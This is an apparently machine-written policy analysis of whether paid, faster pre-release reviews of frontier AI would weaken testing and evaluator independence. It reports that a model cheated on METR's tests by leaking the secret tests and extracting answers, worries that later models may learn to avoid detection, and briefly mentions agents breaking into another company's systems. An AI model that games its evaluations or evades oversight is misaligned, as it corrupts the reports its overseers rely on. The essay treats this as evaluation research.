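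This evidence is stronger than that from the drug studies, mainly because it compares examiners with their own earlier work. A supervisor usually assigns applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner does not receive easier ones. Frakes and Wasserman checked this and found that the size of the companies applying, which an examiner cannot influence, hardly changed across the higher grades. They could also separate promotion from experience, because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade. Grant rates jumped on promotion to GS-14 and then fell by roughly seven percentage points over the next nine years or so. If examiners just became more lenient over time, the rate should have kept rising.

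Weaker supervision could also explain some of the increase, because the last two promotions give examiners more authority to sign off on their own decisions. But grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Informal supervision might still have become lighter, though Frakes and Wasserman thought this unlikely, since an examiner who was shirking would have no reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. The Hamilton Project (2023) later published their proposal, based on this finding, to give examiners more time, especially senior ones.

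The direction of the error carries over best to AI. An examiner who finds no reason to reject an application must grant it, so examiners with less time grant more patents. Similarly, a tester who runs out of time finds fewer dangerous capabilities, and a report that lists no problems reads the same whether the team searched hard or stopped early. The size of the effect does not carry over, because examiners work mostly alone on written documents.

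The patent study also measured hours of work, while the drug deadlines limit calendar time. Six people who test a model for 15 days work as many hours as three people who test it for 30. A faster paid review could therefore avoid the patent examiners' shortage of hours if the fee paid for enough testers, but its last stage would still be rushed, as at the FDA.

### How much interpretation a result can need

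Even the result of an automated test may need days of human judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours, for example, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored such attempts. When METR counted them as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with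 a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those four attempts. This choice could therefore put the model's time horizon below, above or exactly at that length.

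METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors. An evaluator in a hurry could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure, which would have looked ordinary. METR didn't state how many days it had, so its report doesn't establish whether more time would have helped. New tasks that were harder to cheat on might have helped more than extra time.

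METR also described a problem that a developer could not solve by paying for more testing days. METR had access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, but worried that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that an outside tester cannot check this with the usual access before release, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

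A rushed review can also underestimate what a model can do. To measure a model's full ability, evaluators have to find the instructions, tools and additional training that bring it out, a process called elicitation. If they stop early, they may conclude that a model can't write a working cyber attack when it only needed better tools. In a call for proposals on AI evaluations, Coefficient Giving, which funds research on AI risks, listed as an open question how much more ability evaluators find when they put more effort into elicitation. Until researchers can answer that question, evaluators can't say how much a 15-day review would miss that a 30-day review would find.

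### What more staff can and cannot speed up

Some of the work in a review divides easily among more people or machines. Other steps have to wait for one another.

| Part of a review | How money could speed it up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Rent computing power and run more copies of the model | Very little, once the questions exist |
| Long tasks for AI agents | Run many attempts at once | Each attempt, from start to finish |
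| Reading records of what agents did | Bring in more trained readers | Training them and agreeing on what counts as a violation |
| Elicitation | Let several specialists try different methods | Learning from one attempt before making the next |
| Retesting repaired safeguards | Have testers ready | The developer's own work on the repair |
| Laboratory trials with people | Recruit and supervise more participants at once | The experiments themselves |

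Suppose that a 30-day review has 10 days of steps that must follow one another and 20 days of work that divides perfectly. With *k* times the staff and computing power, the review would take:

10 + 20 ÷ *k* days

Doubling both would cut the review to 20 days. A 15-day review would require four times as much of each, and no amount of money would bring it below 10 days unless the team left something out. A team that doubled its capacity but promised a report by day 15 would have time for only half of the divisible work. These figures are assumed, and a real team would do worse because new people need instructions and supervision. An evaluator could still make the same calculation from its own records before advertising a deadline.

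Laboratory trials with people can't fit into the 30-day review window, whatever the fee. To find out whether a model helps beginners do biology experiments, researchers have to recruit participants, randomly assign who may use the model, and wait for everyone to finish the experiments. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. The laboratory work alone took longer than the review window.

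A reviewer could run such trials continuously and use the latest one as a reference point for the next model. It would then need a quicker test to estimate how much more capable the new model was than the old one. Coefficient Giving treated this as another unsolved problem and asked researchers to work out when cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones. If a new model scored much higher on the quick test, the reviewer would know that the latest trial was out of date but would not have a new one before launch.

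Evaluators can do some of the slow work before a model arrives. Coefficient Giving wanted tests built from tasks that take world-class experts days or longer, with results from human professionals and beginners for comparison. Evaluators can collect those human results months ahead, so this step need not lengthen any review.

### A minimum set of tests

A reviewer that sells shorter deadlines could promise to run the same basic tests on every model, whatever its developer has paid. The fee could then buy more evaluators or computing power. If the reviewer had not finished the basic tests by the deadline, it would have to deliver its report late or state in the report which tests were missing.

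A rule that only names the required tests would be too weak, because an evaluator can run the same test thoroughly or superficially. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyber attack in 5% of attempts. A team that makes 10 attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, while a team that makes 50 has about a 92% chance. Both teams could truthfully report that they had run the test. The rule would also need to set the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the minimum effort specialists must spend on elicitation.

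The list of tests would also become outdated quickly. Coefficient Giving warned that models had already reached or nearly reached the top scores on some tests of dangerous abilities. Once most models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly more dangerous one. The reviewer would have to replace tests often, and developers who had planned around the old list would complain that the requirements kept changing.

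A more serious weakness is that the minimum can become the whole review. Evaluators with a promised date would have little reason to go beyond the list, even when a strange result warranted it. No list could have specified in detail a surprise like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. A good rule would leave evaluators some unassigned time, perhaps a fifth of the review, to follow up surprises, and forbid anyone to sell that time. Even then, outsiders would struggle to check whether evaluators had investigated surprises thoroughly enough, though they could easily check whether the list was finished.

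### When the clock starts

A short deadline is especially risky if it runs while evaluators are still waiting for access. Suppose a developer buys a 15-day review but takes until day 9 to deliver the version without safeguards. The evaluators then have six days for the tests that need that version. If the review period began only once they had full access, they would have all 15 days.

The rule would have to define complete access in advance. METR's arrangement with OpenAI suggests some requirements, such as the final model, a version without safeguards, a readable record of the model's reasoning and instructions for setting up the software. The developer would also have to allow enough use of its servers for the planned number of attempts. If the developer changed the model substantially during the review, the review period would restart for the tests that the change affected.

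Developers would object that an evaluator who was running late could always ask for one more document. The reviewer could limit this by checking each submission against a published list within, say, two working days. The clock would then start unless the evaluator had named a missing item. There would still be disputes, for instance over whether a change was substantial.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that the evaluators' 15 days fall before the launch. As long as review is voluntary, a developer can hand over the last item late, release the model on schedule and let the 15 days run afterwards. Only a contract or law that delayed the release until the review ended could prevent this.

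Starting the clock later would not relieve the pressure to finish by the deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors defined a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it, and they expected the penalty to make decisions cluster just before the deadline. If an AI reviewer had to refund the fee for a late report, as the immigration service does when it misses its premium deadline, it would have a reason to stop testing on day 15 regardless of what it had found on day 14. The contract could let evaluators keep the fee when they extend a review to investigate a specific finding, provided that they explain the finding in writing. A reviewer that was behind schedule might then look for a finding to justify the delay, but that would still mean more testing.

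## Whether payment weakens the evaluator's independence

Evaluators who have enough time may still go easy on a developer that pays them. Money can influence a review in four ways. Payment may depend on the result, as with a bonus for a clean report. An evaluator on a flat fee may still soften its findings in the hope of repeat business. A body that gets its budget from a few payers has reason not to upset any of them, even if none has threatened to leave. Payers may also have a say over the evaluator's targets, for instance by negotiating the deadlines its managers must meet.

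How far a priority fee creates each kind of influence depends on who sells it.

| Influence | Government body with a monopoly | Competing private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that depends on the result | None if the fee is flat, though a refund for lateness comes close | Possible unless a law or licence forbids it |
| Hope of repeat business | Weak if review is compulsory, stronger if developers can stay away | Strong, because a client can switch |
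| A budget that relies on a few payers | Only if the body keeps its fees | Strong for a small evaluator |
| A payer's say over targets | Only if the industry helps to set them | Each client negotiates its own contract |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both ban payment by result, but a flat charge for speed can still increase the revenue a private evaluator risks by reporting a bad result. Suppose an evaluator reviews four models a year for one developer, at $1 million each. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 10 percentage points, it costs the evaluator an expected $400,000 in yearly revenue. Adding a $500,000 priority charge to each review raises the expected loss to $600,000.

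At CAISSI, the risk to independence depends on whether the centre keeps the fees. If five developers each paid $2 million a year and the centre kept the money, they would provide half of a $20 million budget. Losing one would cost the centre the salaries of ten evaluators at $200,000 each. If the fees went to the Treasury, as they would by default, the centre would lose no money when a developer stopped paying.

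*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that evaluators who need continued demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. It suggests a larger role for publicly accountable bodies where the risk is serious and private incentives are misaligned. This argument is based on incentives, and no known study has measured the effect in AI, though economists have measured it among pollution auditors and bond-rating agencies.

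### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no firm may audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

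In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for a two-year trial, while the others continued to hire their own auditors.

In the trial, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed the same.

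Towards the end of the trial, the researchers re-checked factories in both groups. Where factories chose their own auditors, the auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but the researchers found that 59% exceeded it.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Trial arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
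| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, although the auditors in the trial still placed too many readings just below the limit. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported higher pollution at the trial factories than at the others, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain the result.

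The trial factories also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories outside the trial increased the measured difference, which shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

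Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from that of random assignment or re-checks. They found that reported pollution at the trial factories jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped on its own, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argued that the reforms depend on one another, because an auditor could keep the higher pay and still take a bribe if there were no re-checks, and would still benefit from a reputation for leniency when seeking to be rehired if assignment were not random.

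The Gujarat study is strong evidence that auditors report differently when someone other than the firm they audit chooses, pays and checks them, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a priority fee. Clients in Gujarat often paid too little for honest work, whereas a developer in a hurry would pay extra. Audit results there were also easier to check, because a second team could measure the same chimney. In AI, a second team could rerun an automated cyber test on a saved copy of the model, but two honest teams might still disagree about how to score a model that cheats on the test.

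A regulator could still sell faster review while copying much of the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. A developer would pay its priority fee to a central body, which would assign an evaluator at random and pay for the overtime. As with the pooled fund, the evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. However, random assignment requires several evaluators who can do the same work, and only one may have the clearances for a classified test.

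### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Payment had a smaller effect on bond ratings, which are agencies' grades of how likely a borrower is to repay. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

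While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The comparison was with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, so a general improvement in the economy cannot explain the rise in S&P's ratings. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the rise lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974.

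S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The comparable case in AI would be a developer that buys many fast reviews and has a model close to the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The evaluator could resolve a few doubtful scores in the developer's favour without inventing a result, and an outsider would find it hard to object to any one of those decisions.

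Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that charged investors. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information, possibly because issuers who pay for a rating also share more of their internal figures. Similarly, a developer that has paid for a fast review might answer questions more quickly and give the evaluator fuller access. The two studies measured different things, so S&P may have become both better informed and more generous to its best customers.

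Charging the users of a rating doesn't remove the conflict either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which an investor client's financial position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. If banks or insurers paid for AI evaluations, they too might prefer particular results. An insurer that had already covered a model's users, for example, would not welcome a report that the model was dangerous.

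Some of the pressure depends on when the client pays. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment upfront. A developer that had to pay its priority fee before testing began could not withhold the money after a bad result, but it could still take its next model to another evaluator.

### The FDA's budget and its negotiated goals

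A drug company that wants to sell in the United States can apply only to the FDA, so the agency has little reason to fear losing customers. The industry has more influence over the agency's budget and targets. User fees cover nearly 51% of the FDA's total budget for fiscal 2026, a record share, according to National Law Review's *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026). The agency's request for fiscal 2027 would raise fee income by another 7.7%. These figures cover everything the FDA regulates, including food. The share is higher in drug review. In a 2020 history of drug approval in JAMA, Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim estimated that in 2018 fees paid about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs.

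The industry also helps set the FDA's review goals. Before each five-year renewal of the fee program, agency officials negotiate the fees and goals with drug company representatives. During the talks, they must regularly consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of their meetings with the industry. The agency then sends Congress its recommendations, including a letter listing the goals it has agreed to meet. Congress can change the terms, but it has to act before the fees expire, which leaves little time to reopen a finished agreement.

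Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim argued that over four decades the FDA had come to accept less evidence and more indirect measures of benefit, such as a laboratory result instead of longer survival, while its reviews became shorter. Industry fees paid for much of the growth in the agency's work. Their history shows that these changes happened together, but not that the fees caused the agency to lower its standards. Congress also passed laws encouraging faster approval, and patient groups campaigned for them.

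The FDA argues that a company owes the application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, and that the goals commit it to a decision by a certain date, not to an approval. Olson found that fees had little association with adverse reactions once she accounted for review speed, which gives this defence some support. But companies that negotiate shorter deadlines may still get a less careful decision without discussing a particular drug.

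Negotiating fees with industry, as the FDA does, would give each company more influence in AI than in drugs. The FDA negotiates with trade associations that represent many drug makers, while CAISI has agreements with only five developers. If two of them provided most of the income from priority fees, they could ask for a 15-day deadline and threaten to return to the standard queue if refused. Officials could limit this influence by setting the minimum tests and staffing before they discuss fees, so that developers could negotiate only over time the tests don't need.

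### How AI evaluators are paid

Most of the outside groups that now test frontier models are small nonprofits, and no common rule governs their funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). He said that evaluators needed a viable business model and that it was unclear who would pay for their work.

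METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and a limited amount of free use. METR therefore doesn't depend on fees, but it still needs the developers' cooperation. A developer that disliked a report could refuse access to its next model, and METR would have no contract to enforce.

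METR has still published unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is only one case, and Anthropic would have attracted bad publicity by excluding a critic while promising more outside scrutiny.

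Other evaluators sell their services. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits in its pilot projects would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

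Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a harsh report could endanger its other business with Anthropic. A small nonprofit has no other business with the developer to protect, but one evaluation contract could pay half its staff. A rule covering only evaluation fees would not address Accenture's other business, and banning such business would still leave the nonprofit dependent on its contract. Regulators would need to know how much of an evaluator's total income comes from each developer, including income from unrelated work.

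Some of an evaluator's ties to AI companies don't appear in its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie pointed out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and that former employees may still own shares they cannot yet sell. An evaluator's staff may also hope for a job at a company they assess. A priority fee wouldn't create these interests, so a regulator that banned the fee but ignored shares and job offers would leave much of the conflict in place.

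### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Accenture's appointment followed a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Weeks later, both companies were still negotiating with evaluators and, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

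Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

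Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to similar redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it receives no fee.

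Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR also keeps its embedded team separate, so that colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's findings. This partly addresses the risk that, under priority arrangements, an evaluator serving several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. It also means METR can't easily move staff between teams when a developer wants a faster answer.

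OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two published reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
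| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four projects covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had also wanted to study internal incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

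Apollo's terms protect it from some kinds of pressure. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

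OpenAI employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. In October the company dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if staff fear for their jobs.

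Developers already have a great deal of influence under these arrangements without a priority fee, because they choose the evaluator, set the scope and can end the relationship. It is unclear who pays for the work at OpenAI, but even an unpaid evaluator can lose access. A fee for speed would add to this influence, especially where the developer paying it could also replace the evaluator. Fixed terms would help. If a developer had to keep an evaluator for three years and could not cut its access after a harsh report, paying for an earlier start would give the developer much less power over the findings.

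### A tax-funded centre under political pressure

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still come under pressure from the officials above it. Congress funds CAISI, but the White House has taken increasing control of its work. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out an executive order that President Trump had just signed. White House officials also had it remove the announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

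Some officials believed that the White House had forced out the centre's director in April because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. If they were right, political pressure can also work against a particular developer. An official who dislikes a company could push for a harsh finding or a slow review, and the company could not switch to another evaluator.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

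On 8 November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The former officials did not describe a case in which anyone had changed a result. There are also legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help someone repeat the attack.

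Tax funding therefore removes a developer's financial leverage over the evaluator, but neither tax funding nor a priority fee would protect the evaluator from the government. Even if CAISSI kept the fees, the White House could still dismiss its director or stop its reports. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its main findings by a set date, with redactions only for security or trade secrets. Both rules would help whether taxpayers or developers paid for the tests.

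Publishing the reports would also help show whether payment was affecting the results. Duflo and colleagues detected false reports because a second team had measured the same factories, and Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. If CAISSI sold priority while its reports stayed secret, nobody outside government could compare its paid reviews with its unpaid ones, or with another evaluator's findings on the same model. A law that allowed a priority fee could require a second evaluator to repeat part of the testing on a random sample of models, perhaps one in five as in Gujarat, and to publish how often the two disagreed.

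## Whether scrutiny would shift toward smaller developers

Paid priority could hurt smaller developers even if every evaluator stayed honest. The worry that scrutiny would "shift toward" them can mean that they would wait longer for a review, that evaluators would test their models more rigorously than those of larger competitors, or that nobody would test their models. A long wait can also reduce scrutiny, because a developer may give up on the review and release its model untested.

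Smaller developers would wait longer if payment decided the order of review, the review team was busy and the fee paid for no extra capacity. In the earlier queueing example, the wait for developers who didn't pay rose from nine weeks to 14.4 once half of all developers paid.

Smaller developers would face harder testing, at least by comparison, if a large developer bought a shorter review and the evaluators dropped some tests to meet the deadline. The same would happen if evaluators went easy on regular clients, or if they trusted a large company's safety team but checked every claim from a small one. But paying a fee can also bring a developer more scrutiny, as in the earlier example where one developer's fee secured four of the six evaluators.

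Smaller developers' models would go untested if the rules exempted them, if the reviewer ran out of time, or if review was voluntary and the wait was too long. Much therefore depends on what larger developers' fees pay for.

| What the larger developer buys | Smaller developer's wait | Testing of the smaller developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier place in the queue | Longer | As thorough as before, if the developer stays in the queue |
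| A shorter review with fewer tests, in the same order | Shorter, because the team is free sooner | More thorough than the payer's |
| A larger share of the same evaluators in a fixed window | Unchanged | Less thorough than before |
| Additional evaluators | Unchanged or shorter | Unchanged |

A longer wait mostly hurts the developer, while an untested model can hurt the public. A rule that fixes one problem may make the other worse. For example, exempting small developers from review would end their wait, but it would also end the testing of their models.

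### The burden of a $5 million fee

Suppose a priority review cost $5 million, half of CAISSI's yearly budget. A developer with $50 million in yearly revenue would spend 10% of it on a single review. Anthropic, with reported annualised revenue of $65 billion in July 2026, would spend less than 0.01%.

The smaller developer would also get much less for its money. If a new model adds 5% to revenue, as in the earlier estimate, selling it 30 days sooner is worth about $205,000 to the smaller developer and $267 million to the larger one. The fee is 24 times the smaller developer's gain and about one-fiftieth of the larger one's. On these assumptions, a developer would need roughly $1.2 billion in yearly revenue to recover the fee. A new model can add far more than 5% to a young company's revenue, but even if it doubled the smaller developer's revenue, the 30 days would bring in $4.1 million, which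 is less than the fee.

Revenue alone doesn't show what a company can afford. Z.ai, a Beijing developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The fee would equal almost 5% of its revenue but less than 0.01% of its market value. A start-up with rich investors might pay for faster review because its next funding round depends on a launch. University groups and nonprofits that publish models have neither large sales nor such investors, so the fee would shut them out most completely.

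A developer that can't pay the fee may lose as much by waiting if the law forbids it to release the model without a review. Suppose a start-up loses $4 million a month. The extra 5.4 weeks behind paying developers in the queueing example would cost it about $5 million, the same as the fee. Amuse on X gave a similar warning about the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, saying that a small developer's investors and engineers may leave before it can get an order to stop development overturned.

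### Who has seen the White House framework

Even without a fee, smaller developers already know less about federal review than large ones do. In August 2026, administration officials briefed a handful of technology companies on the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 and said they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their discussions.

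On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the other signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could distort the market, help those companies capture their regulator and entrench the use of their models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were also pressing the White House about it in early October.

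The letter predicts harm to smaller developers but gives no example of one that has lost a customer or delayed a launch. Officials may not have briefed open-source companies simply because the review would not cover their models. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). But this would not explain a failure to brief a small company with a closed model, and if the exemption stands, it leaves a whole class of models outside the review.

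Smaller developers may also soon find it harder to hire private evaluators. Six companies promised to hire external auditors under the White House accord. If they choose from the few organisations that know how to test frontier models, those organisations will have less time for other developers. A large consulting firm could do the work without causing this shortage.

### The models in CAISI's published evaluations

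In 2024 the US centre and its British counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of closed American models, including *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and a December report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Several of the US centre's later reports cover Chinese open-weight models. It published results on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

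These reports are a poor guide to whether the centre tests smaller foreign developers harder than large American ones, because the public has not seen most of its more than 40 evaluations. For the GLM-5.2 report, at least, CAISI gave the American models used for comparison much the same tests as the Chinese one. It switched off some of the safeguards on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the capability tests.

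Ease of access explains only part of the pattern. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation. Private evaluators can do the same, and Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But anyone can also pay to use a closed model once it is on sale, and CAISI tested the American models in the GLM-5.2 report through commercial cloud services. Access therefore doesn't explain why CAISI wrote a separate report on GLM-5.2 and used the American models only for comparison.

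Risk explains some cases better than others. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working cyber attack, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the study. But CAISI found that the strongest closed American models were significantly better at cyber attacks. Kimi K2 Thinking also hardly seems an urgent danger. CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, and in its first month people downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1.

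Policy explains most of the rest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. This would explain why CAISI counted Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads and measured how often its answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English). Neither measurement helps show whether the model could help build a weapon. The timing also suggests a political choice, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the month after the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

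Congress has its own reasons to want such reports. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. It also said the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. An expensive review could make it harder for a small American developer to supply such a model.

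The published evaluations therefore show that the centre has examined Chinese models, but they provide little evidence of how it would treat a small American company. A better test would compare how many days evaluators spent on models of similar capability from large and small developers, but the centre hasn't published those figures.

### Whether size tracks danger

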